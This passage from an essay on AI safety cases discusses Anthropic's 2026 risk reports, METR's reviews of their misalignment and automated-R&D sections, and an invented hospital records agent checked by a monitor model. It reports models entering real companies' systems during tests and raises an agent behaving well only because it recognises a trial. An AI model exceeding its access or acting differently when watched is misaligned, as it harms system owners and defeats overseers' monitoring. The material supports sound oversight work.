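This reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the team can still choose doubts that it knows how to answer, so people outside the team should be able to add to the list. One proposal for frontier AI would go further and have reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Neither fact shows that an opposing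 argument would be useless for AI, and courts hear opposing arguments in every contested lawsuit.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for frontier AI on similar grounds. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. They agree that a case becomes "paper safety" when its authors write it at the end to approve a decision. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether AI companies will use safety cases as engineers intended. With the Nimrod, an experienced aircraft manufacturer did not always do so.

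### A low risk and a weak argument for it

Anthropic's August 2026 report claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this rating was worse than the previous report's "very low". The company supported the rating by arguing that its models were unlikely to be able to do much harm unnoticed, that serious hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit many of the harms from misalignment.

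METR published its review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

They were much more critical of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

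The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions in response to its comments. They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced for METR staff that month.

An outside expert agreed with Anthropic, but a regulator who asked only about that agreement would have missed that the company probably lacked a reliable way to discover that its models were dangerous. Both findings matter because they apply for different lengths of time. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities becomes less secure with every improvement in the models, while good monitoring might remain useful for the next one. A safety case should therefore state which sub-claims its conclusion depends on, so that readers can tell when the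 conclusion may no longer hold.

METR's reviews were similarly mixed on the risk that AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was "very low". The August report rated it "low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed about the catastrophic risk but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. The blog post on the August report adds that Anthropic's best tests of this ability were saturated. Models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart, and a threshold gives little warning if the test cannot show when a model crosses it.

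### A safety case for a hospital agent

An invented example with lower stakes shows how a safety case can combine evidence about process and results. Twelve hospitals want an AI agent to manage access to patient records. When a nurse moves to a new ward, for instance, the agent changes which files she can open. A second model, the monitor, checks each change before it takes effect and sends doubtful ones to a staff member. A wrong change could let someone read the records of patients they are not treating.

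The developer's top claim has two parts. During the first six months, no more than one in 400 of the changes that take effect will be wrong, and no single change will expose more than 200 patients' records. It offers four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor lets through no more than one wrong change in 400 | A random sample from a trial | The people who check the sample misunderstand the access rules |
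| No single change can expose more than 200 patients | The records system rejects larger changes, and engineers failed to force one through | An old administrator account bypasses the limit |
| The trial resembles normal use | Trial requests match last year's in type and number | A strike brings in hundreds of temporary staff |
| Staff will reverse a wrong change within a day | Drills with planted errors | Nobody ran the drills at night |

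The developer also describes how it trained the agent on the hospitals' access rules. That description would help an investigator explain an error, but it gives little support to the first sub-claim unless the developer can show that the same training reduced errors elsewhere. The design of the records system supports the second sub-claim much more strongly, because engineers understand how a fixed limit works and can check that it applies to the agent's account.

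The case assumes that the developer will not replace either model during the six months and that the agent behaves in normal use as it did in the trial. The hospitals can easily check the first assumption, but the second may be wrong without anyone knowing.

In the four-week trial, the agent proposes 50,000 changes while human staff continue to make the real ones. The monitor stops 1,000 of the proposals and passes the other 49,000 as harmless. Staff find that 300 of the stopped proposals were wrong.

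### Practices from document search

The developer and the hospitals agreed before the trial that the limit would be one in 400 and that the whole 95 percent confidence range, not just the best estimate, had to fall below it. Otherwise the developer could have responded to a disappointing result by arguing for one in 300. Anthropic's August report lists changes since the previous report to two of the company's thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be improvements, but readers can judge them better if the company also reports how its models would have done under the old thresholds.

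Judge Peck declined to set a number in *Da Silva Moore* partly because one important document could matter more than many trivial ones. The hospitals can allow for this with a second rule that pauses the project if any proposed change would open more than 100 patients' records to the wrong person, whatever the overall rate. But a limit agreed in advance may still be unreasonable. At the trial's pace, about 320,000 changes would take effect in six months, and a limit of one in 400 would allow about 800 wrong ones. The hospitals have to decide whether patients should accept that, perhaps by finding out how often their own staff make the same mistake.

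The 1,000 proposals that the monitor stopped cannot show what it missed, so the hospitals check a random sample of 5,000 of the 49,000 it passed, as lawyers sample the documents their software discards. The checkers do not know which ones the monitor nearly stopped. They find five wrong changes, or one in 1,000.

This implies that the monitor caught about 86 percent of the wrong changes and missed about 49. The 95 percent range for the error rate is 0.03 to 0.23 percent, so the agent just passes the limit of 0.25 percent. The sample cannot rule out a much rarer error, or one that the checkers would also overlook. It also cannot show what an agent would do outside the trial if it behaved well only because it recognised the trial.

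Four of the five errors involved agency nurses, who work at several hospitals and accounted for 500 of the 5,000 sampled changes. Their error rate was 0.8 percent, compared with about 0.02 percent for everyone else. With only four errors, the true rate for agency nurses could be from 0.2 to 2 percent, but the developer cannot show that it meets the limit. The hospitals decide that people will continue to handle agency nurses' requests. Because they excluded these requests after seeing the results, they should test the narrower system on a fresh sample. Separating results by group can reveal a weak group only if someone thinks to check it, and the next problem might involve one that no one has checked, such as patients who share a name.

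Someone then has to sign the safety case. The developer's head of safety could certify the process, much as a lawyer signs a discovery response, by stating that the company ran the trial as described, reported every result and disclosed every defeater it knew about. In a separate statement, she could certify the measured error rate and its range. The hospitals' medical director should sign for the decision to accept the remaining risk, because the developer's staff should not make that decision for the patients.

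Separate signatures make it harder for everyone to assume that someone else has checked. They also give an investigator somewhere to start if the agent causes harm. But they do not guarantee that the claims are true, as QinetiQ's endorsement of the Nimrod safety case showed, so the head of safety should have to record which evidence she examined herself and which she took on trust.

The hospitals also pay an outside challenger to look for defeaters. She writes 200 requests meant to cause trouble, such as one from a nurse who has just left or one that uses a colleague's account, and the agent handles 30 of them wrongly. Because she chose the requests for this purpose, the 15 percent failure rate does not estimate how often the agent fails in normal use. But the failures show the developer what to fix, and they may show that one of the assumptions is false.

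Preparing for outside review can lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had entered real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

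A challenger may still be unable to show the public why she reached her conclusion. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers still had to trust its interpretation of evidence that, METR said, often had several plausible readings. In the hospital case, the challenger could give a regulator the full evidence and publish a shorter version.

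Finally, a developer should have a duty to reopen the case when someone finds a gap, just as a litigant has a duty to correct an incomplete discovery response. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

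This search was far larger than the first, and finding the known incidents was a useful check. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them was weak evidence that the method would catch a different kind of incident. The first stage also resembled the keyword search in *Biomet*, because Claude could review only transcripts that the scan had flagged. Reviewing a random sample of the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts would test that stage directly.

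The hospitals should decide in advance to reopen their case if there is a new version of either model, a new type of request, or a serious error that the monitor missed. The agent would then stop making the affected kind of change until the developer had collected new evidence. Without such a rule, the developer could treat each error as an isolated mistake and leave the top claim unchanged.

The duty works only when somebody notices the problem. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed that one of its classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous content) had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The company then raised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The hospitals could draw a new random sample of passed changes every month, which would reveal a common failure within weeks, but they would still depend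 on the 200-patient limit to contain a rare one.
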